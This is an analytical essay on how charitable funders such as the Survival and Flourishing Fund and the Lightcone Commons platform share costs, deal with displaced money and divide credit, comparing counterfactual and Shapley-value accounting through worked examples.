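In 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started making speculation grants, which are quick grants outside its main round. It began with about 20 volunteer "speculators" and a combined budget of about $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By early 2025, there were about 40 speculators and the budget was about $20 million.

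The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains how SFF deducts these grants. If a group has already received Y dollars and the round recommends a total of Z, the group gets a further:

max(0, Z − Y)

A group with a $50,000 speculation grant and a $200,000 recommendation gets another $150,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the group keeps its $50,000 and gets nothing more. The early grant therefore displaces the later one dollar for dollar, up to the recommended amount.

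In the 2025 round, $6.15 million of the recommended money had already gone out as speculation grants, and another $0.59 million in speculation grants exceeded what the round recommended. The excess can be large for a single grantee. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a lab at the Australian National University that had received $480,000 when the round recommended only $32,000.

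If the round would have funded a group anyway, a speculation grant mainly gets the group its money sooner. A round takes six to eight months. For a 10-unit project that loses half a unit for each month without money, getting the money six months early saves 3 units.

Speculators' budgets depend on how well their grants are rated in the round. Suppose a speculator with a $200,000 budget makes a $50,000 grant, which is later judged in the round to have done as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best opportunity. If Tallinn has decided to return $3 for each dollar of value measured this way, the speculator gets $99,000 back and ends up with a budget of $249,000.

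This rewards speculators for finding good projects early, but also for choosing groups that the round would have funded without them. A grant to a good group that the round's evaluators will underrate may have more impact, but it shrinks the speculator's budget.

A speculation grant can also get a group into the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. In 2024 the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists, received a $10,000 speculation grant and was then recommended for a total of $520,000. The first $10,000 could have had a large effect if no other speculator would have provided it.

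The deduction stops Tallinn from paying twice, but two funders can still cover the same need. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already received $577,000 in speculation grants when the round recommended $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $60,000 from Tallinn. The speculation grants could be deducted only from Tallinn's $60,000, so the think tank was due to receive $517,000 more than the two recommendations combined.

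That year, SFF coordinated with Lightspeed Grants, which was also funded mainly by Tallinn and had many of the same applicants. SFF included Lightspeed's grant amounts in its own calculation before deciding its grants. SFF doesn't appear to automatically deduct for money from unrelated funders, but a recommender can allow for it by drawing a lower curve.

### How Lightcone Commons divides the cost

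On Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators each enter a funding order, which lists what they would fund first, up to what amount, and what they would fund next. Funders can list projects, evaluators whose judgement they want to follow, or both. When several funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.

Suppose funder A brings $1 million to the round and funder B brings $2 million.

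| What they want | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Both want to give a project $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Only A wants to give a project $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Only B wants to give a project $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| A wants a project to have $150,000, and B wants it to have $300,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

Each funder spends 10% of its budget on the shared project in the first row. In the last row, they share the first $150,000 and B pays the rest alone.

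Habryka's earlier halfway rule gave a group $150,000 if one funder wanted it to have $100,000 and another with a similar budget wanted it to have $200,000. Under the new rule, the group gets $200,000, and the less enthusiastic funder pays $50,000 of it. A group therefore doesn't lose money when a less enthusiastic funder joins.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with further rounds every three months. His tentative list of funders in *Lightcone Commons* was:

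- Tallinn, with $10 million if other funders provided another $10 million
- Dustin Moskovitz, with about $5 million
- Two anonymous donors, with at least $3 million and $2 million
- The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, with about $2 million each
- Two individuals, with about $300,000 between them

Without Moskovitz, the others on the list would contribute about $9.3 million, just short of Tallinn's condition. Whether Tallinn puts $10 million into the round could therefore depend on Moskovitz's $5 million, though Tallinn could still give his $10 million through SFF.

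The LTFF's managers planned to direct up to three quarters of its remaining balance, about $2.8 million, mainly through this round. Habryka was one of those managers, so Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed the waiver but thought the larger conflict of interest was that evaluators might favour friends and former colleagues.

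Other funders pay a 3% platform fee on top of their grants, plus 2% to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow, with discounts for large amounts. Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations by 23 October 2026, but no results appear to be public yet. The cost-sharing rule matters for projects with several funders, and the final list of grants would show how many there were.

### How this differs from waiting

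Sharing the cost doesn't reduce displacement. If B would have paid the whole $300,000 alone, A's $100,000 frees $100,000 of B's money, just as it would if A had paid first while B waited. But when they share the cost, the funders divide it before either pays, and B spends the freed money on the next project on its list.

In the earlier volunteer's dilemma, two funders who can't predict each other average 10 units each, and sharing the cost raises this to 12 each. The 5% fee on their combined $200,000 is $10,000, which would have done 0.4 units of good at their next-best projects, much less than the 4 units they gain together. But if they could have agreed to share the cost over the phone, they would be paying the fee mainly for evaluation and paperwork.

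A funder can also see some of the displacement before committing any money. The platform simulates how participants would split each grant, so the funder can compare the results with and without its budget. The difference is what its money adds within the round. The simulation can't show whether a funder outside the round would have paid for the same grants.

To finish a round, every funder has to approve its final grants. If one changes its budget or order, the others get a chance to respond. After they have all approved, they have two months to send the money, and Lightcone bars funders from future rounds if they miss that deadline. This makes it harder for a funder to claim interest in a project and then leave another to pay, but it can still withdraw before the final approval.

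### Whether a funder can gain by misstating its priorities

A funder can sometimes gain by leaving out a project it likes. If A drops the shared $300,000 project and B still pays for it, A saves $100,000, but B might drop it too. In the volunteer's dilemma, a funder does better by waiting if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to pay. If the two would share the cost when both pay, the threshold rises to 75%, because each would then pay less.

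Participants can see each other's funding orders by default. If A sees that B plans to fund the project, A is more tempted to leave it out. But B can also see when A has dropped a project that A praised last week, and can respond before the round ends. This check works best if funders expect to deal with each other again and care about their reputations.

The S-Process can also reward a recommender for ranking a shared favourite second. Suppose two recommenders have $150,000 each and both want a project to have $100,000. If both rank it first, each pays $50,000. If one starts with a different $100,000 project, the other pays the full $100,000 for the shared favourite in the meantime, and the one who ranked it second saves $50,000.

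Lightcone Commons would remove this advantage if everyone whose money reaches a project pays a proportional share, wherever they rank it. To avoid paying, A would then have to rank the project so low that A's money ran out before reaching it. Habryka's announcement doesn't specify whether the split depends on who reaches a project first.

Giving outside the round can also lower a funder's share of the cost of joint projects. Suppose A wants to give $500,000 to projects that no other funder wants to support. If it funds them directly and brings only $500,000 to the round, its share of joint projects falls from a third to a fifth. It then pays $60,000 of the shared $300,000 instead of $100,000, and B pays the $40,000 difference. A also avoids the platform fee on its outside grants.

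But A loses if it funds the shared project outside the round. If A gives that project $100,000 directly and brings its remaining $900,000 to the round, it also pays about $62,000 of the $200,000 still needed. Its total is then about $162,000, instead of the $100,000 it would have paid with all its money in the round. So a self-interested funder would use the round for projects the other funders also favour and support the rest of its favourites directly.

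Lightcone could base each funder's share on its total giving to the field instead of the amount it brings to the round. That would remove this advantage, but total giving would be hard to check, and the change might put off the largest funders.

Applicants have their own reason to exaggerate how much money they could use. In the S-Process example, the first group could use up to $200,000 and got $100,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, its curve starts at the same value but falls half as fast, so it gets the whole $150,000 and the second group gets nothing.

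### When a large funder stays out

Coefficient Giving isn't on the list of first-round funders, though its expected AI safety commitments for 2026 are at least 40 times the size of the round. If A and B share a $300,000 project that Coefficient Giving would have funded, they free $300,000 of its money, and their fair split doesn't change that. With the running example's values, they add 12 units instead of 30.

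If a funder with $100 million joined A and B's round, it would pay about $291,000 of any $300,000 project that all three wanted, and A and B would together pay about $9,000. Nearly all of A's and B's money would go to projects the large funder didn't want. That would help A and B find work the large funder had rejected or overlooked. The large funder would save little money by joining, but it might still join to learn what the others know.

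Moskovitz's participation is a partial case of this. He accounts for about $5 million, or roughly 21%, of the money on the tentative list. If every funder wanted the same project, he would pay about 21% of its cost. If his foundation, Good Ventures, would otherwise have paid for all of it, the round would free Good Ventures' money at the other funders' expense, even if he didn't intend that.

Tallinn also gives through two programmes at about the same time, since SFF planned its 2026 recommendations for the autumn. To avoid funding the same need twice, one programme could decide its grants first and the other could include them in its calculation, as SFF did with Lightspeed.

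### Whether shared evaluators make funders more alike

Habryka says a funder that brings its own evaluator to Lightcone Commons needs only two or three hours to make a final decision. He suggests about 10 hours for choosing among the platform's evaluators and 50 for choosing projects directly. Busy donors therefore have a strong reason to rely on the same few evaluators.

Four of the seven evaluators confirmed for the first round are also SFF speculators: Habryka, Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is MIRI's president and Yudkowsky its co-founder. A fifth evaluator, Caleb Parikh, runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and headed the LTFF. If one of these programmes turns a group down, some of the same people may evaluate it at the next one it applies to.

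Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of overlooking a good project. Three funders using different evaluators whose mistakes are independent would all overlook it less than 3% of the time, compared with 30% if they relied on the same evaluator. Sharing an evaluator also increases the overlap in the projects funders want to support, which increases displacement between them.

The rules limit this risk because nobody can veto another funder's grant, and evaluators can recommend groups that never applied. Recommenders who share applications and discussions can still disagree sharply, as they did over MIRI in 2025. That year SFF also recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two recommenders publicly opposed the grant. Without a veto, unusual projects can get funded, including some that other evaluators consider harmful.

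For the first round, the gain in coordination probably outweighs the loss of independent judgement, because most AI safety funding is still outside the platform. That could change if many new donors from AI companies join and choose the same evaluators. Lightcone could help keep evaluators' judgements independent by hiding each one's first funding order from the others until all have submitted one. The evaluators could then discuss their orders without copying each other's first impressions.

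## How counterfactual and Shapley accounting treat displaced money

In the running example, A and B together do 14 units of good. Without A the total would be 10, so A's counterfactual value is 4. B's is also 4. If each funder reports its counterfactual value, the two reports add up to 8 and nobody claims the other 6 units.

A funder's Shapley value is the amount it adds when funders join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. The funders' Shapley values always add up to the total they produce together.

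| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 10 | 4 |
| B joins first | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 7 | 7 |

Let a be what A would achieve if B didn't exist, b what B would achieve if A didn't exist, and t what they achieve together. A's Shapley value is:

(a + (t − b)) / 2

A's Shapley value is the average of its counterfactual value, t − b, and what it would have achieved without B.

The difference reverses when a project needs both budgets, and counterfactual value exceeds Shapley value. Suppose a project costs $200,000 and is worth 20 units, and each funder alone could only pay for a 4-unit project. Each funder's counterfactual value is 16, because if either drops out, the other can fund only the 4-unit project. These values add up to 32, although the large project is worth only 20. Each funder's Shapley value is 10. A one-to-one match gives the same numbers if neither side would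 give without the other.

Suppose A still has $100,000 but B has $250,000 and acts as a funder of last resort. Without A, B would pay for the 10-unit project and put the other $150,000 into its marginal grants, for a total of 16 units. Together, A and B produce 20 units.

| Case | Alone | Together | Counterfactual values | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal funders, one best project | 10 and 10 | 14 | 4 and 4 (sum 8) | 7 and 7 |
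| Project that needs both | 4 and 4 | 20 | 16 and 16 (sum 32) | 10 and 10 |
| Small donor and funder of last resort | 10 and 16 | 20 | 4 and 10 (sum 14) | 7 and 13 |

In the last row, the small donor's Shapley value is 3 units higher than its counterfactual value. Those 3 units are credit for being ready to pay for the 10-unit project if the large funder hadn't been there, not for anything the donor changed.

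A's grant would be worth 7 units if there were a 50% chance that B would not pay. The two-funder Shapley value in effect uses that 50% chance, whatever the evidence about B. If A thinks B is 95% likely to pay, A's grant is worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3 units, but its Shapley value is still 7.

### Including the next use of freed money

Both measures give wrong values if the total leaves out what B does with its freed money. If only the 10-unit project is counted, the joint total for A and B is 10 instead of 14, and each funder has a counterfactual value of 0 and a Shapley value of 5.

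Nuño Sempere works through a case like this in *Shapley values* (2019), using an example from the 2018 forum post *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets. If it hadn't, DFID (the UK's aid department at the time) would have spent $500,000 on them. Values in the table are in dollars' worth of bednets.

| DFID's next use of its $500,000 | Foundation: counterfactual | Foundation: Shapley | DFID: counterfactual | DFID: Shapley |
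|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $750,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Half as valuable as bednets | $750,000 | $875,000 | $250,000 | $375,000 |

Leverage needs the same care. Suppose the bednet charity's $1 million instead draws in $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent it on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual value is $1.2 million and Gates's is $400,000. These add up to $1.6 million, $200,000 more than the value of the bednets. The Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to the correct $1.4 million.

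The 2018 post also warns that a counterfactual estimate of A's impact must let other funders respond to A's absence. In the running example, if an evaluator removes A but holds everyone else's actions fixed, B still funds its 4-unit project and the best project gets nothing, so A's grant seems to be worth 10.

### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Sempere argued in 2019 that donors who each maximise their counterfactual impact can achieve less in total. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10, but the total is 20 instead of 15. Shapley values rank the two plans correctly, because they credit each donor with 7.5 units under the first plan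 and 10 under the second.

This shows that donors shouldn't choose a plan by comparing their claims under each one. It's weaker evidence against counterfactual reasoning itself. If Bob will fund P whatever happens, Alice does 15 units of good by joining him and only 10 by funding Q, so she should fund P. If Bob is open to persuasion, getting him to switch to R while she funds Q adds 5 units, which is part of her counterfactual impact. This argument comes from an author reply in the comments on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*. The commenter who had proposed the example agreed in principle but doubted that organisations calculate their impact that carefully.

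Sempere's second complaint is that counterfactual value can disappear when people duplicate each other's work. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus and would have done so without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact, but each gets half the credit under Shapley values.

He also wanted credit not to depend on who acts first. Suppose a government builds vaccination clinics and a charity then reminds parents to use them. Because the clinics already exist, the charity can claim all the extra vaccinations. If the charity had been ready first, the government could have claimed them instead. Funders A and B might be tempted to claim credit the same way, with A reporting the 10-unit project it paid for and leaving B to report the 4-unit one. Those reports add up to 14, but A gets more credit only because it paid first.

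The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four of these properties: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable participants get equal credit, someone who never adds anything gets none, and a participant's credits for two separate projects can be added together. In *Shapley Values II* (2020), Sempere lists several other properties that people can reasonably want but the Shapley value lacks, such as giving more credit to people who put in more effort. For example, if Peter tells Anna about a project and Anna then provides all the money and work, Peter still gets half the credit as long as both were necessary.

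### Dividing the gain in the SCI dispute

Sempere's 2020 post also applies the idea to GiveWell's disagreement with a donor over how much SCI, the deworming charity, should receive. Under GiveWell's compromise, half of the donor's $1 million added to SCI's funding and half displaced other donors' money. Sempere proposed a more general rule that divides the gain from cooperating equally, after counting what each side could have done alone, where the displaced money goes, and how much each side values those uses.

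Suppose for simplicity that the donor cares only about extra dollars for SCI, and GiveWell cares only about dollars displaced to GiveDirectly, the cash-transfer charity. If neither could have achieved anything without the other, they split the $1 million equally, and SCI gains $500,000, as it does under GiveWell's compromise.

But if the donor could have found another project it valued as much as $400,000 for SCI, the gain from cooperating is only $600,000. The donor gets the $400,000 plus half of the gain, so $700,000 should go to SCI. Sempere assumed that the donor had no useful alternative, perhaps because it relied on GiveWell's research. He warned that if the donor did have one, an equal division would be too harsh on it.

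The donor could instead have kept quiet and added the full $1 million to SCI. If that counts as its outside option, cooperation has no gain to divide and none of the money should be displaced. So whether GiveWell's compromise was fair depends on whether staying silent was a legitimate alternative, which the formula can't determine.

Sempere also describes how the donor and GiveWell could trade credit for their impact. The donor gives $1 to SCI, and GiveWell gets half the credit. Each further dollar does less good at SCI, so the donor prefers to spend its second dollar buying GiveWell's half of the credit for the first. GiveWell sends that dollar to GiveDirectly. If they keep trading this way, half the money goes to each charity.

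This assumes the donor and GiveWell agree on a price of $1, although the donor would pay more and GiveWell would accept less. An equal gain is also hard to define when two funders value different things. Sempere notes that a unit of value to GiveWell may not be comparable with one to the donor.

### When the other funder has already decided

Ranking grants by a simple Shapley value can lead a donor to waste money. Suppose a donor has $5,000 and two options. The first project needs exactly $5,000 and would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% sure to fund it anyway. The second would save one life, and no one else will fund it.

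A simple Shapley calculation treats the two donors as interchangeable and gives each half the credit for the first project, or 1.5 lives. The second project gets credit for only one life, so the donor picks the first. But the donor's money then saves only about 0.003 lives on average, when it could have saved one.

The example assumes that the other donor's money does no good if it isn't needed. If the freed $5,000 would save 1.2 lives elsewhere, the first project is the better choice, because funding it adds about 1.2 lives. Whether the Shapley ranking is wrong therefore depends on what the other donor does with the freed money, which a simple calculation leaves out.

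Counting the freed money doesn't always fix the ranking, though. Suppose A knows of a 6-unit project that B would never fund, and B will certainly fund the 10-unit project if A doesn't.

| A funds | Total | A's counterfactual value | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10-unit project | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| The 6-unit project | 16 | 6 | 6 |

The Shapley values favour the 10-unit project, which gives the lower total.

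A more careful Shapley calculation uses the best result that each funder or group of funders could achieve. Either funder alone would pay for the 10-unit project, and together they could produce 16 units, so each gets credit for 8. But to calculate this, they first have to find the best joint plan, and once they have it, they already know who should fund what.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a similar objection to Sempere's first post. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards project P. Alice can either complete P, producing 15 units of value, or fund project Q, producing 10. In a simple Shapley comparison, Alice gets 7.5 units of credit for P and 10 for Q, so she would leave P unfinished. Ord suggested that she treat Bob's decision as fixed and use Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still "live". If only one funder has yet to decide, that funder's Shapley value equals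 its counterfactual value.

Sempere replied that this lets other donors exploit Alice. Another donor could commit early to a favourite charity so that Alice pays the rest, even if she would rather support something more effective. This is a real risk when two funders deal with each other repeatedly. But Alice can weigh this risk when deciding whether to complete P, and refuse if completing it would encourage too many similar commitments.

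Sempere also tested Shapley values on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that works much like displacement. You and three other people can save 100 trapped miners. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place, and you can save ten other people on your own. You should leave, because 110 people then survive instead of 100. If you took credit for a quarter of the miners, you would stay, because 25 is more than 10. Sempere's method compares your Shapley value under the two outcomes, which is 28 if you leave and 26 if you stay. It correctly favors leaving, but only by 2, even though leaving saves ten more lives.

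### When other funders adapt

David Manheim defended a more cooperative approach in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023). He argued that effective altruist funders had become large enough to affect what other big funders do, so they couldn't act as if they always moved last. Even if the Global Fund has already committed this year's money, it can respond to GiveWell's choices next year. Manheim thought GiveWell's crowding-out estimates encouraged it to get other funders to pay instead of working with them to do the most good overall.

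He used vaccines to show how this could go wrong. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of producing a vaccine. The chance that a particular team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%. If each team claims credit only for that case, their claims add up to 37.5% of the vaccine's value, although the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If the vaccine is worth three times the cost of one attempt, each team expects to get back 37.5 cents per dollar, so none of them tries.

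A commenter, tobycrisford, answered that the 12.5% figure is correct only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they might drop out for the same reason, a team's chance of making the difference is higher. If both drop out, it's 50%, and the remaining team can expect $1.50 per dollar. Teams with the same goals can agree on how many of them should try.

He also gave an example where Shapley values lead to too many attempts. Suppose success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2, with the same 50% chance. One or two attempts have a net value of 2, but three have a net value of only 1. If all three teams try, each has a Shapley value of one third, so a team that goes ahead whenever its Shapley value is positive will always try. But the third attempt adds only 1 unit and costs 2, so its counterfactual value is −1, and a team using that value would correctly stay out. Another commenter,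 Vasco Grilo, replied that a positive Shapley value only means that trying is better than doing nothing, and that teams should compare it with their other options.

MichaelStJules, also in the comments, argued that the solution to Manheim's problem was to model counterfactuals better, including how other funders would respond. Since Shapley values add up to the total, a group that wants the highest total can compare totals directly. Manheim accepted that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited his post. But he thought that telling funders to model counterfactuals better was like telling them to get the right answer without explaining how to cooperate.

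Suppose A leaves the 10-unit project to B this year and funds its own 6-unit project, so the total is 16 instead of 14. B may be annoyed and wait next year. If A waits too, the 10-unit project gets nothing, and next year's total is 6 + 4 = 10 instead of 14. A gains 2 units now and risks losing 4 later, so it should fund the 10-unit project this year if leaving it to B would raise the chance of a standoff by more than 50 percentage points. A can only guess that probability, but talking to B could improve the guess. A could also offer to pay for half of the next project they both like.

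### Reporting a fund's results

Several funders' counterfactual claims can all be correct and still not add up to what they achieved together. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* imagines a donor, Victoria, who hears about effective giving from Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income. She finds a good charity through an evaluator and gives it $1 million. Nobody would have donated the money if either Victoria or Giving What We Can had not been involved, and without the evaluator it would have gone to an ineffective charity. Each of the three can therefore correctly claim to have made a $1 million difference, even though their combined impact is also $1 million.

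In *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), the charity founder Joey compares this with a problem at the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Separate teams estimated deaths from different diseases, and some counted the same death two or three times.

*Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) uses a fixed rule to avoid double counting. Giving What We Can estimates that each pledge to give 10% of income leads to about $15,000 in donations to highly effective charities that would not otherwise have happened. Under its guidance for 2025, it and its partners claim $10,000 per pledge for the work that leads someone to sign, and Giving What We Can claims the other $5,000 for keeping in touch with the pledger afterwards. This rule is much easier to apply than a Shapley calculation, but it doesn't adjust for how much each organisation mattered in a particular case.

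Displacement usually causes the opposite problem. A and B can each claim only 4 of their 14 units, so adding up their reports underestimates what they achieved together. The same could happen if AI safety funders who support similar projects all published counterfactual estimates. Funders that rely heavily on matching offers would look too effective when their estimates were added up.

*Malaria bednet and medicine overlap* recommends that the credit claimed by organisations that displace each other's funding add up to 100%. Shapley values do this, but they depend on who counts as a participant. Suppose A has $100,000, B has $200,000, and their combined funding produces 18 units of value. A's Shapley value is 7 and B's is 11. If B's two programme teams, with $100,000 each, count as separate funders, all three funders get 6, so B's total rises to 12 although nobody has changed a grant. If there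 are ten funders with $100,000 each, their Shapley values are 4.6 each. A's counterfactual value is 4 in every case.

Adding participants can also make the same work look more expensive. Sempere imagines that saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator, someone who popularises the idea, and a donor who gives $5,000. The donor's counterfactual cost per life is $5,000, but the Shapley cost is $20,000 because the donor gets a quarter of the credit. A fund that switched to Shapley values would look worse than an equally effective fund that still reported counterfactual values.

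Calculating a Shapley value also requires estimates of what would happen without each funder. A small donor has to guess what its money would have done in a field without Coefficient Giving, which is even harder than guessing whether Coefficient Giving would have funded one interpretability project. The number of possible combinations of funders doubles with each added funder, reaching 256 with eight.

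Lightcone Commons may be one place where Shapley accounting is practical. Its software already simulates grants with and without a funder's budget, so it could in principle simulate every combination of the eight funders on its tentative list. Someone would still have to put a value on each result, and the calculation would leave out money from funders outside the round. But the funders could use it for a joint report in which their credits add up to what the round achieved.

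In a fund's report, the assumptions behind an estimate are more useful than a single figure for credit. A fund could say that it values a project at 10 units, thinks there was an 80% chance that another funder would have paid for it, and values that funder's next grant at 4 units, so its grant added 5.2 units. Readers who disagree can change the numbers, and the other funder can say whether the 80% is about right.

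### Choosing the next grant

A fund should compare possible grants by their counterfactual value, which depends on how other funders will respond and what they will do with freed money. The Shapley value doesn't measure this because it includes credit for situations that the fund doesn't face. A small donor with a Shapley value of 7 for the 10-unit project adds only 4 if B would have paid.

Shapley values can be more useful while several funders are still deciding and willing to plan together. The funders should first look for the plan with the highest total value. In the earlier example, A funds the 6-unit project that B won't support, and B funds the 10-unit one. If each reports only the value of the project it paid for, B looks much more effective than A, and A has a reason to compete for the higher-value project next time. With Shapley values, each gets 8 units of credit, so A doesn't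 lose credit by leaving the 10-unit project to B.
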